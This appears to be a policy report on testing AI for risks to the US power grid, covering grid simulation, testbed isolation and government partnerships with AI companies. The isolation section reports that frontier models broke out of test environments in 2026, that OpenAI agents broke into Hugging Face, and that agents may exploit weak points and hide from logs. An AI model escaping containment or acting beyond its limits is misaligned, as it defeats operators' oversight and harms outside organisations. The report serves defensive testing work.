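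DHS kept its three categories in a November 2024 framework that divides up the work of reducing these risks. Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024) reports that the framework makes recommendations for cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and public bodies. CESER promised an updated energy assessment by the end of 2024, and the pillars of its AI-FORTS programme now divide research in a similar way.

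Events have changed how these threats are understood more than new documents have. In 2024 the sector agencies mostly treated attackers' use of AI as a possibility. In November 2026 the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* described such threats to operational technology (OT) as "no longer hypothetical" and reported that attackers were using AI to find vulnerabilities and target industrial controllers. The coalition is an industry group with an interest in more spending on OT security, but it drew on roundtables with nearly 70 people from infrastructure, government and cybersecurity.

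The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is harder to place in either scheme. OpenAI's agents carried it out, so it was both an attack using AI and a design failure in an AI system, and the victim was a different company. A scenario for infrastructure could therefore name an AI agent as the actor, with no criminal directing it.

### When many utilities depend on one model

Neither set of categories gives much indication of how many utilities would fail at once. *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), warns that AI is becoming essential to running the grid while the investment behind AI is concentrated in a handful of companies. AI's data centres in turn depend on power, water and telecommunications. The paper also predicts that AI will gradually replace some human labour, leaving fewer chances for people to step in. It compares this with the 1990s,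 when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet; they have struggled with cyber threats ever since.

Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several systems fail together from one cause. Suppose ten neighbouring utilities use AI to forecast demand, and each tool has a 1 per cent chance of a dangerous error on an extremely hot day. If the errors are independent, the chance that five or more utilities go wrong on the same day is about 1 in 40 million. If all ten tools run on the same model and the heat triggers the same error in each, the chance is 1 in 100. Testing the tools one at a time would show a 1 per cent error rate in both cases. A utility that underestimates demand can usually buy power from its neighbours, but not if they have all underestimated demand too.

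Organisations can also lose access to a shared model. In 2026, "one external decision" cut off many organisations' access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, according to TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, an opinion article by a director at the technology company Origina. This kind of outage can happen even if the model is accurate and nobody has hacked it.

A testbed can reproduce both problems. Engineers would simulate several utilities at once, each using a product built on the same model, and subject them all to the same heatwave. In a second run, they would withdraw the model from every utility at the same moment. To pass, operators might have to keep the power on for 24 hours using their older methods. Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* similarly calls for stress tests of the infrastructure that AI runs on, so that one broken component doesn't cause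 a systemwide outage.

The agency first has to find out which products share a model, since two vendors may sell different-looking tools built on the same one. RAND Europe and the UK AI Security Institute are developing ways to monitor such dependence, with detailed work on energy and water. RAND's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK's critical national infrastructure* notes that little is known about where British operators use AI or how much they rely on it. An American agency could start by asking utilities to name the model behind each AI product they buy.

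It is also unclear who would organise such a test, since AI is not one of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors. In August 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed making it one, with CISA leading on its cybersecurity, according to SC Media's *Report calls for AI sector to be designated critical infrastructure* (2026). Until that happens, CESER could run the test for electric utilities, but testing a model that also serves water companies and hospitals would require several agencies to cooperate.

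### The missing likelihoods

Biden's order required the lead agency for each sector to assess AI risks by January 2024. Nine agencies produced 17 assessments, covering the 16 sectors and one subsector. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined all 17 in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It found that every assessment described how its sector used AI or might use it, and 16 fully described ways to reduce the risks. But only one estimated how likely any of the risks was, and none measured both likelihood and the size of the harm.

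Without both, an agency cannot tell which risks deserve attention first. Ten of the 17 assessments did not match their remedies to particular risks, and the other seven did so only in part. GAO did not say which sector produced which assessment, but none measured both, so that finding applies to energy too.

The agencies told GAO that 90 days was too short and that they had little data on a fast-changing technology. DHS also didn't ask for likelihoods in its template. It issued an improved template in August 2024, but that version still didn't fully cover likelihoods. DHS agreed to fix this by March 2025.

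It has not yet done so. President Trump ordered a review of federal infrastructure policy in March 2025, and DHS says no sector risk assessments can go ahead until the review is complete. As of July 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation as open, with an estimated completion date of March 31, 2027. An agency that plans a testbed before then will have to make its own estimates.

### Ranking scenarios when probabilities are poorly known

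The historical record puts only a loose limit on estimates of risk. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on that risk. If a certain kind of attack had an annual chance of 10 per cent, the probability of 30 years without one would be about 4 per cent, so after 30 such years the true chance is probably lower. It could still be 5 per cent or one in a million, and nearly all of those years came before AI could help attackers.

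Expert judgment fills some of the gap. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), models nine cyber scenarios, including one on disrupting infrastructure. For one scenario, the researchers asked nine security experts for estimates, let them discuss their differences, and asked again. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about the chance that a step would succeed. For the other scenarios, the researchers relied on experts simulated by language models, whose estimates of uplift were often lower than the human experts'.

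In the models, the AI available at the time appeared to increase risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The researchers advised against using their exact numbers to make decisions, and AI has become far more capable since. Their method is more useful for finding where experts disagree.

Under its October 2026 strategy, CISA will concentrate on infrastructure whose failure would do the most harm and help the White House build a National Risk Register that quantifies infrastructure risks, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Strategy Prioritizes Proactive Cyber Defense, Highest-Risk Infrastructure*. Ranking threats by severity alone avoids guesses about probability, but it would always put the worst imaginable disaster first, however unlikely. CISA also plans to move away from "threat-agnostic, all-hazards approaches". If it follows that plan strictly, it could neglect common-mode failures, many of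 which involve no attacker.

Broad bands are a reasonable compromise. Murray and colleagues describe one such scheme, by Wisakanto and colleagues, whose bands span orders of magnitude, so experts need only agree whether a chance is nearer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. In the table below, a severity of 1 means about $10 million of damage, with deaths converted into dollars as regulators do, and a plausibility of 1 means an annual chance of about 1 in 100,000. Each further point on either scale is a tenfold increase. Plausibility is given as a range because experts disagree. All scores and costs are illustrative.

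| Scenario | Severity | Plausibility | Sum | Testability | Cost of test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: a gang uses a frontier model to cut off a city's power | 2 | 4–5 | 6–7 | High | $3 million |
| Grid: a shared model fails at ten utilities in a heatwave | 4 | 2–4 | 6–8 | Medium | $2 million |
| Biological: a small group uses a model to help start an epidemic | 6 | 1–3 | 7–9 | Low | $8 million |
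| Chemical: a small group uses a model to help make a toxic agent | 3 | 2–4 | 5–7 | Medium | $4 million |

Agencies should add the scores rather than multiply them, because each point stands for a factor of ten. On these scales, the sum is the number of zeros in the expected annual damage, so a sum of 7 means about $10 million a year and a sum of 9 means about $1 billion.

The epidemic's lowest sum equals the highest sums for the gang and the chemical attack, so it ranks at least level with them even if the most optimistic experts are right about it. The shared model's rank is less certain because its range overlaps with all the others. Before paying for a full test, the agency could survey which utilities use which models. If only two of the ten share one, the severity score would fall.

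The sum excludes testability and cost because they don't affect how dangerous a scenario is. Including them would rank the gang scenario first, largely because a grid is easier to simulate than an epidemic. They matter when the agency decides how to spend its money. With $10 million, it could test the epidemic and shared-model scenarios, or it could test everything except the epidemic for $9 million. The first choice covers the larger estimated risks, but laboratories can test only some of the steps towards a biological attack, and only with harmless substitutes.

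The agency should therefore ask what it would do after each possible result. If it would press for the same safeguards against biological misuse whether the model passed or failed, it could press for them now and spend the $8 million on a different test whose result might change what it does.

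## Building the simulated grid and keeping it isolated

How realistic a simulated grid has to be depends on the threat scenario. A good model of power flows may be enough to show what happens when ten utilities underestimate demand in the same heatwave. To test whether a gang that has broken into a utility's control network can cut power to a city, engineers also need a working copy of that network. A more realistic simulation usually costs more and takes longer, so engineers can try fewer cases.

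### Power flow and the N-1 rule

The cheapest option is a software power-flow model. Engineers enter how much power each generator produces, how much each town uses and the electrical properties of each line. The software then calculates how much power each line carries. In the simplest version, the flow on a line is

flow = (θ₁ − θ₂) / x

where x is the line's reactance, the main part of its impedance, and θ₁ and θ₂ are the voltage angles at its two ends. A voltage angle measures how far the alternating voltage at one place runs ahead of the voltage at a reference point.

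In the first section's example, a power station sends 180 megawatts to a city over a direct line with a reactance of 1 unit and a detour with a reactance of 2. The angle difference between the station and the city, d, is the same for both routes, and each route carries d divided by its reactance, so d/1 + d/2 = 180. This makes d equal to 120, so the direct line carries 120 megawatts and the detour 60. On a large grid, the software simultaneously solves one such equation for each bus (a point where lines, generators or customers connect). Fuller versions also calculate voltages and energy losses.

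Grid operators use power-flow models to check whether a grid meets the N-1 rule, which requires it to keep working within its limits after the loss of any single line, transformer or generator. The software removes each component in turn and recalculates the flows. The example fails this check because, if the direct line breaks, the detour can carry only 50 of the 180 megawatts, and the city needs another 130 from elsewhere. An AI tool's advice can look sensible while every line is working and still fail the check, so testers should repeat the check after each switching action the tool recommends.

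Researchers often use the IEEE 118-bus test grid, a simplified version of part of the Midwestern grid in 1962. It has 186 branches (lines and transformers), so there are 186 single-branch outages to check. Branches can also fail together, and there are 17,205 possible pairs (186 × 185 / 2) and more than a million sets of three.

A computer that solves each case in a hundredth of a second could check all the pairs of branches in three minutes. If an AI tool has to respond to each case and takes ten seconds, checking them takes two days at one level of demand, and about 48 years if testers repeat the checks for every hour of a year. A real grid with 10,000 branches has about 50 million pairs.

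Testers therefore have to sample cases or search for bad ones. If the tool handles 300 randomly chosen pairs, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it fails on fewer than 1 per cent of all pairs, but that still allows for roughly 170 dangerous ones. They could instead search by taking the 20 single outages that strain the grid most and combining each with every other branch, which gives 3,510 pairs. This would miss some important cases, such as two lines that back each other up, where losing either one may look harmless but losing both may cut off a town.

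Software can help testers find unsafe control actions that nobody had anticipated. To find such actions, CESER has described running an emulated system many times with different inputs and analysing the results with Sandia's Dakota software. According to MeriTalk (2026), Argonne National Laboratory has helped develop an AI model that does grid computations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can. Using it would speed up the grid calculations but not the AI tool under test. Testers would also need to recheck the worst cases with conventional software, in case the fast model is wrong.

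The software need not cost much. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) reports that the French grid operator RTE uses an open-source program, pypowsybl, for its own studies. Preparing a model of a real grid has usually taken longer than running it. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, reports in *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) that Carnegie Mellon University's SUGAR software cut that work from several days to minutes or seconds on an ordinary laptop.

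### Simulating the seconds after a fault

A power-flow model shows the grid after it has settled, but not whether it would settle at all. Engineers use a time-domain simulation to find that out. It calculates the state of the grid many times a second, using equations such as this one for each generator:

inertia × acceleration of the rotor = mechanical power in − electrical power out

A short circuit near a power station briefly reduces the electrical power leaving it, while steam keeps driving the turbine, so the rotor speeds up. If breakers disconnect the fault soon enough, the rotor falls back into step with the grid. Otherwise, the generator slips out of step and has to shut down, which may overload other generators. A power-flow model could show the grid in a safe state after the fault, even if the real grid would never reach that state.

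A 20-second simulation in steps of 5 milliseconds needs 4,000 rounds of calculation, so testers can try far fewer cases. They also need details of each generator's inertia and controls, which are often harder to get than data about lines. Most time-domain simulations also leave out the control network, so in them every measurement arrives correctly and every breaker opens on command.

### Emulating the control network

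Emulation adds the control network. Engineers run real control-room software on virtual machines, which are computers simulated inside another computer, and connect them to a simulated grid. *SCEPTRE* (Sahakian, Abate and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source system of this kind from Sandia. When an operator clicks to open a breaker, a command travels across the emulated network in the same format as on a real one. A virtual field device receives the command, the simulated line opens, and new readings return to the operator's screen.

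The Sandia team demonstrated the system on a fictional utility with four virtual field devices and one real industrial controller. A simulated attacker sent the controller unauthorised commands to switch a breaker off and on again. The system kept its power when a nearby generator was at 50 megawatts, but the same switching blacked it out at 100 megawatts. The demonstration needed both an emulated network, to show that an attacker could send the commands, and a grid simulation, to show that they could cause a blackout.

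One mid-sized server is enough for most such models, and engineers can restore the simulated grid after a blackout with a few clicks. But the virtual field devices are generic, so they leave out flaws specific to one manufacturer or software version. They also run at normal speed, so testing ten minutes of grid operation takes ten minutes. Engineers will struggle to connect these devices to a grid simulation that runs slower than real time.

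Sandia National Laboratories' STAISYS (Scaled Testing for AI Systems) project relies on this kind of emulation. Sandia plans statistical experiments "at scale", which matters because measuring an error rate precisely takes many runs. If an AI tool makes a dangerous error in about 5 per cent of runs, testers need about 1,800 runs to measure that rate to within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence. At ten minutes each, these runs would take nearly 13 days on one emulated grid, or about 15 hours on 20 copies running in parallel.

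Many runs reduce the error due to chance, but not the error due to a poor model. If the emulated relays react faster than real ones, 1,800 runs will give a precise result for a grid that behaves differently from the real one. Sahakian and colleagues acknowledge that much work remains on checking such models and estimating their uncertainty. Sandia's August 2026 description of STAISYS gives the project's goals but no results yet.

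### Connecting real devices

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the simulator sends a real relay, controller or battery the signals it would receive in the field, and the device's response changes the simulation. Sandia researchers tested a controller this way to see whether it still worked when messages arrived late or data links slowed. One of the researchers told Sandia Lab News that computer simulations can miss such problems. The team then took the system to a wind-power site and a small local grid in Lubbock, Texas.

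The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), formerly the National Renewable Energy Laboratory, does this on a larger scale with a platform called ARIES. According to *ARIES in Review* (O'Neil, 2026), the platform covers two campuses and includes thousands of hardware devices. NLR lists a 44-petaflop computer, real-time grid simulators and two "controllable grid interfaces" rated at 7 and 20 megawatts. These interfaces supply real electricity with programmed disturbances, such as a sudden drop in voltage, so engineers can watch how a full-size battery responds without disturbing the public grid.

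ARIES also has a cyber range, where researchers can connect buildings, solar arrays and multi-megawatt wind turbines to a virtual network and put a human operator in the loop, according to NLR's *Cyber Range*. An agency could use this set-up to test an AI tool together with the person who has to accept or refuse its advice. NLR has already used ARIES to study the strain AI puts on the grid. Its engineers tested a backup power supply for AI data centres, made by ON.energy, and used both grid interfaces to simulate the data centre's demand and grid disturbances, according to NLR (2026).

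Testing hardware shows how one device behaves, so a relay from another manufacturer may need its own test. Engineers also have to install and wire each device, and a harsh test can damage it. The rest of the grid is still simulated, and the simulation may be wrong.

### Testing on a live grid

The most realistic option is an isolated piece of real grid. Idaho National Laboratory (INL), where engineers ran the Aurora test, has a range on an 890-square-mile desert site. A utility supplies the power, and line crews can rearrange the network and deliberately create electrical faults, according to INL's *Critical Infrastructure Test Range Complex (CITRC)* (2026). The laboratory spent nearly $40 million and almost ten years modernising the grid there, as Space War's *Idaho researchers unveil enhanced electric power grid test bed* reports. The grid now has up to 32 miles of distribution line and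 16 miles of transmission line, at up to 138 kilovolts. In July 2021 INL connected a mobile substation and protective relays to it for a full-scale cybersecurity experiment.

The closest precedent for testing new software on live equipment is DARPA's RADICS programme, which ran from 2016 to 2020. It focused on black starts during a cyberattack, when operators must restore power without help from a neighbouring grid. Engineers from the University of Illinois built the testbed and, after early laboratory exercises, moved it to Plum Island, a federal site off Long Island. By the sixth exercise, it had three small utilities joined at 13.2 kilovolts (Roehrs, 2020, *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration*).

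In the week-long November 2018 exercise, volunteers from real utilities worked with researchers to bring power to a "critical asset" on the island while a red team attacked them. They had to route electricity to it, substation by substation, from the only utility still running (Defense One, 2018). Twelve private-sector organisations sent teams over two years.

The move to live equipment exposed weaknesses in the tools. Tim Yardley, who led the testbed work, said that some of them relied on assumptions that probably wouldn't hold in a real emergency. One tool used machine learning to detect abnormal software in grid controllers from their radio emissions. At its first exercise, the sensor wasn't sturdy enough for field conditions, and its warnings weren't reliable enough for operators to act on. Its developers had fixed both problems by the last exercise, in October 2020. In that exercise,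 utility and National Guard volunteers, rather than the researchers, ran the tools. An AI test should also have people other than the developers run the tools, because control room staff will need to use them without the developers' help.

Reports of success from RADICS call for some caution. The chief scientist of the National Rural Electric Cooperative Association wrote in T&D World's *Situational Awareness for Black Start Recovery* (2020) that the association's GridState system had given an accurate picture of the grid in every exercise so far. But the association developed GridState, and the programme held only seven exercises, with different attacks, which is enough to find flaws but too few to estimate an error rate. Three small utilities also cannot reproduce a failure that spreads across several states.

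An agency can use simple tests to choose cases for more realistic ones. For the line-switching tool, it might run thousands of outage pairs in a power-flow model, the worst 500 in a time-domain simulation, 50 in an emulated network and five with real relays, and then try one on a live line. It should add a few randomly chosen cases at each step. Otherwise, the later tests will never cover the kinds of failure that the power-flow model cannot represent.

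### Getting data for the test

A realistic model needs realistic data, and much of that data is secret. A detailed map of a grid's weak points would help an attacker, so federal rules restrict access to it, and researchers usually must sign a nondisclosure agreement. Picault and Goubet note that most demonstrations of AI agents in this field use simplified cases, while a grid operator's own studies involve large networks and confidential data. A good score on the 118-bus grid may therefore be a poor guide to performance on a grid with thousands of buses. That test grid has also been public for decades, so a frontier model may have seen solutions to it in training.

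One option is to bring the AI system to the data. In July 2026 NIST launched a testbed programme that evaluates models on sequestered data, which are kept from the people whose system is being tested, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. A utility could similarly run an AI tool on its own records and release only the scores, under a contract with the tester. Preparing the records may also be getting easier. The Energy Department reported in September that Sandia's C2E2 project had cut the time needed to prepare energy-system data from about two months to a few hours, according to ExecutiveGov.

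Another answer is synthetic data, which a computer generates to resemble real records. NLR produces such data on its cyber range for testing AI. Synthetic data does not reveal any real utility's weaknesses, and testers can generate as much as they need, but it may lack the rare events that matter most. If a dangerous kind of storm has a 10 per cent chance of occurring in any year, three years of real records have a 73 per cent chance of containing no such storm. A generator trained on those records would then have no example of one to reproduce.

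Synthetic data can also treat failures as independent when in reality they happen together. Suppose a grid has 100 power stations, and each is out of service 5 per cent of the time. If the software that generates the data treats these outages as independent, the chance that 30 or more stations are out at once is less than one in a trillion. In February 2021 a cold spell in Texas disabled nearly half of the state's generating capacity by freezing both power stations and gas supplies. Testers can add such an event by hand, using weather records from that week. They would learn whether an AI tool can handle it, but not how often to expect it.

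### Isolating the test

A testbed lets engineers observe failures, so they have to isolate it to keep those failures from causing damage outside. Without isolation, a faulty AI tool might send a command to a breaker that isn't part of the test, or an AI agent told to attack a copy of a utility might attack a real one. Isolation also protects the results, because an agent with open internet access might look up the answer to a task and appear more capable than it is.

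The models that broke out of test environments in summer 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies. Johnson reports that many researchers at leading AI companies think there may have been hundreds or even thousands of similar cases. In October, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA issued guidance with ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision. These organisations include a national laboratory that tests such agents on a simulated grid.

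NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without being instructed to and that compromises the operator's limits or human oversight. Its examples include unauthorised use of physical actuators, the devices that move equipment. Opening a real breaker that testers had put off limits could count as a control incident even if the agent never accesses an outside computer.

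The agencies advise testers to assume that agents will often find and exploit weak points. An agent should have only the access its task requires, so one that forecasts demand should have no way to operate a breaker. Testers should block all network connections except those on a short list, and route those through a monitored gateway. Where possible, they should use each test environment only once. This is easy with an emulated network, which engineers can delete and rebuild, but a real relay keeps its settings between runs, so engineers have to restore and check them each time.

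Complete isolation is often impossible with a frontier model, because the AI company usually runs it on its own servers. The testbed needs a connection to the company, and the gateway should pass only messages to and from the model. A laboratory could avoid the connection by running the model on its own machines, but it would then have to protect the model's weights from theft. Links to other laboratories and to participants working from home, which RADICS used in its last exercise, are also possible routes out of the testbed.

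The test grid also needs electrical isolation, because a short circuit on a test line can disturb anything else on the same supply even when every data link is cut. Starting in 2019, INL added a transmission connection that separates its test grid from the rest of the site, which allows riskier high-voltage experiments, according to Energy Central. The RADICS grid on Plum Island was separate from the island's own supply, and its substations had safeguards for equipment and operators. For an AI test, some of these safeguards should be physical, such as a switch that cuts the power whatever the software does.

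Testers also need to notice when isolation fails. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies advise monitoring the model, the software around it, the computer and the network, and keeping the agent away from the logs. The agencies also want humans to help test these controls before use, with AI systems helping only where a mistake could not harm critical systems. This limit matters at a laboratory whose test lines run near working ones.

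If an agent breaks out, isolating the computer it started on may not be enough, because agents can act through several connected services. Participants at a NIST workshop raised this problem, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, and the workshop report calls for more work on withdrawing an agent's credentials. In a grid testbed, stopping an agent halfway through a switching sequence could also leave a line overloaded, so engineers should have conventional controls ready to take over. The agencies advise testers to do two things before restarting: rebuild the environment from verified copies, and confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's actions.

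## Working with universities, utilities and AI companies

A laboratory can build a simulated grid on its own, but it usually needs other organisations to supply the AI system, the grid data and some of the people. AI companies have the models and know how to get the best performance from them. Utilities have operating records and the control-room staff who would have to act on a tool's advice. Universities have researchers who know how to design experiments and graduate students to run them. National laboratories have test grids, classified computers and staff with security clearances.

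The partners in a testbed have different aims. An AI company wants to find dangerous abilities in its models before its customers do, and may hope that a government test will reassure buyers. A utility wants to know whether a product works before paying for it, but does not want to reveal weak points in its own systems. University researchers need results they can publish, and laboratories want early access to models and money for equipment. The partners should agree on terms before the first test, when none of them knows whether the results will reflect badly on it.

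### Access to the model

Most testers reach a frontier model through an interface, sending questions to the company's servers and receiving answers. This is cheap and keeps the model's weights safe. But the company may be able to see the questions, which is unacceptable for classified work, and it could change the model during a test. Testers who have the weights avoid both problems and can retrain the model to see what a thief could do with a stolen copy, but they have to protect the weights from theft. As a compromise, the company can install a copy in a secure government cloud, where testers can ask classified questions without handling the weights. An agency doesn't need an agreement with the company to test a model whose weights anyone can download.

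The partners also have to decide whether to leave on the model's safeguards, such as its training to refuse dangerous requests. One model might complete 40 of 100 attack tasks with its safeguards off and two with them on, while another completes three with them off and two with them on. A test with safeguards on would give both the same score, although the first is far more dangerous if someone gets round its safeguards, so testers need both versions. Developers frequently give the Commerce centre, now CAISSI, models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Some of the centre's agreements also waive the company's terms of service so that staff can try to trick a model into misbehaving, as NIST (2026) explained to an advisory committee. A university team without a waiver may lose its account for trying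 the same thing.

Testers often have little time before a model's release. Executive Order 14409 allows up to 30 days for covered frontier models. The blackout test in the section on threats needs 60 teams for five days each. With ten copies of the network, the trials would take all 30 days and leave no time for analysis. A longer window costs the company sales. Testers could start earlier on an unfinished version, but further training might change what it can do. It is usually more practical to run automated tests before release and trials with people afterwards, and CAISSI's agreements allow for both.

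### Results, secrets and costs

A vendor that owns the results can publish only the good ones. If a tool has a 30 per cent chance of passing a test and the vendor runs the test three times, the chance of having at least one pass to publish is about 66 per cent (1 − 0.7³). The partners can prevent this by listing every planned run in advance and sharing ownership of all the results.

Companies often want a veto over publication, while academics want to publish everything. One reasonable compromise is to give the company and the utility a fixed period, perhaps 60 days, to fix flaws and ask for the removal of secrets, but no right to change the conclusions. National laboratories often work with companies under cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), which can keep results confidential for up to five years, by which time the tested model will probably be obsolete. Even when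 the details must stay secret, the agency could publish which version it tested, for how long, and whether the model met the conditions set beforehand.

Since 2015, federal law has let the Energy Department and the federal energy regulator exempt sensitive grid information from public records requests. An exemption doesn't prevent accidental releases like that of the Aurora documents, so the utility is still safer keeping its data and sharing only scores. Regulators can also fine a utility for violating mandatory security standards, and a test might reveal a violation. Unless the agreement settles who would report it, the utility's lawyers may advise against taking part.

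Outside researchers can generally use the Energy Department's large research facilities free if they publish their results, but pay the full cost if they keep the results private. Applying this sensible rule to a testbed would mean that taxpayers pay for its work only when other utilities could learn from it.

### NNSA and Anthropic's nuclear classifier

Secrecy is an especially serious obstacle in tests involving nuclear weapons. In April 2024 NNSA began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet to check whether it would share dangerous nuclear information, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The pilot later expanded to the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

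Anthropic also wanted to detect dangerous conversations that ordinary users had with its models. But NNSA couldn't share its classified knowledge with the company, and Anthropic had to protect its customers' conversations. After a year of red-teaming, NNSA wrote a list of risk indicators that help distinguish a conversation about developing a weapon from one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list's classification level allowed Anthropic's staff to see it.

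Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into harmful and benign. It used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones, ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels. Anthropic then refined the classifier and repeated the process. It announced the classifier in August 2025.

The classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the benign ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 per cent. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* gives the number of prompts as more than 300. Since every error was a missed harmful prompt, about 73 per cent of the prompts must have been harmful. With 300 prompts, that means about 219 harmful ones, of which the classifier missed 11, and 81 benign ones. A classifier with a true false-alarm rate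 of 3.6 per cent would still have a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 81 benign prompts.

As with Sandia's C2E2 detector, even a low false-alarm rate matters when real threats are rare. A rate of 1 per cent would produce 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 innocent conversations about nuclear topics. The classifier raised false alarms when Anthropic began running it on a share of real conversations, flagging some that were only about news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless.

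The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members didn't know it was running. Its miss rate on real traffic is harder to measure, because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations it missed. That rate may be higher than 5.2 per cent, since the classifier and its test prompts both drew on NNSA's guidance, and a real attacker might disguise a request in a way NNSA didn't anticipate.

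Anthropic promised to share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could copy it. For its own research, the forum instead held workshops in 2025 on theft of nuclear material and sabotage of civilian nuclear facilities, topics that companies can study without the most secret weapons information. Even so, the forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026) describes secrecy as a significant barrier for companies that want to design tests, and proposes developing ones that use no sensitive information. It also suggests that testing the physical and cyber defences of nuclear sites may be more useful than testing models, because an attacker's main obstacle is getting the material.

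A dispute over military uses then put the partnership at risk. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). Idaho National Laboratory had been trying out Claude for coding, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash*.

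In August a federal judge sided with Anthropic against the wider restrictions, but in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's right to exclude the company, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*. It is unclear whether the dispute interrupted the nuclear tests. An agency that depends on one company's model should also have an agreement with a second company, in case it loses access to the first because of politics or a contract dispute.

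### Commerce's agreements and the TRAINS taskforce

An agency can avoid negotiating its own terms with AI companies by working through CAISI. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with the centre since 2024. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements too, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. These voluntary agreements permit tests in classified environments, and by May the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. It also has research agreements with METR, RAND, Carnegie Mellon University and others, which give it access to private benchmarks and data.

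The centre chairs TRAINS (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), the taskforce that ten national laboratories joined in 2024. Its members develop tests and jointly red-team models and assess risks. The centre passes the findings to national security officials, and evaluators from other agencies may join its tests. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than 10 agencies, according to NIST.

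A power-systems laboratory could therefore have its engineers help test a new model without a separate agreement with the company. It might first have to argue that the tests should cover the grid. The Department of Energy listed critical infrastructure among the taskforce's subjects in 2024, but the centre's March 2026 summary of its national security tests covers only cyber, chemical and biological abilities.

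CAISSI is also a fragile intermediary. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. According to two former officials, the administration recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute its findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money. Utilities cannot learn from evaluations that the centre doesn't publish, so an energy laboratory that takes part in them should negotiate permission to share any findings that concern the grid with utilities.

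### The Genesis Mission

The Energy Department has much larger deals with AI companies through the Genesis Mission. In December 2025 it signed agreements with 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, according to *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed* (Edwards, 2026). A consortium followed in February. In October, 11 partners committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, according to *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026). Nvidia is contributing $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google are also contributing.

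OpenAI's share is 20 times CAISSI's annual budget, although credits probably cost a company less to provide than their stated value. The department also required large teams to have an industry partner when applying for a $293 million round of funding, and companies outnumbered universities and national laboratories in the first 278 team awards.

By November the mission had 297 research projects at 369 institutions, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026). At least one, GridFM 2.0, could be useful in a testbed. Led by Brookhaven National Laboratory, it is meant to use AI to simulate up to a billion grid scenarios in 24 hours. That is enough to check all 50 million pairs of outages on a grid with 10,000 branches, at 20 levels of demand. But GridFM is itself an AI system, so engineers would have to measure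 its errors before using it to evaluate other AI systems.

### Energy testbeds in Europe and Britain

In Europe, universities, companies and grid operators are building a shared testing facility called AI-EFFECT. It is one of three energy AI testing projects that the EU helps to fund, according to the European Commission. EPRI Europe, the European arm of the Electric Power Research Institute, coordinates 19 organisations. Instead of constructing a new laboratory, they are connecting existing ones in four countries, as CORDIS's *Accelerating trustworthy AI for Europe’s energy transition* describes:

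| Country | Lead organisation | What it works on |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Technical University of Denmark | AI that coordinates power grids with district heating |
| Germany | Fraunhofer | AI for local power grids, compared with conventional engineering methods |
| Netherlands | Delft University of Technology | AI that relieves overloaded grids, in an experimental control room |
| Portugal | INESC TEC | Sharing local energy data with consumers' consent |

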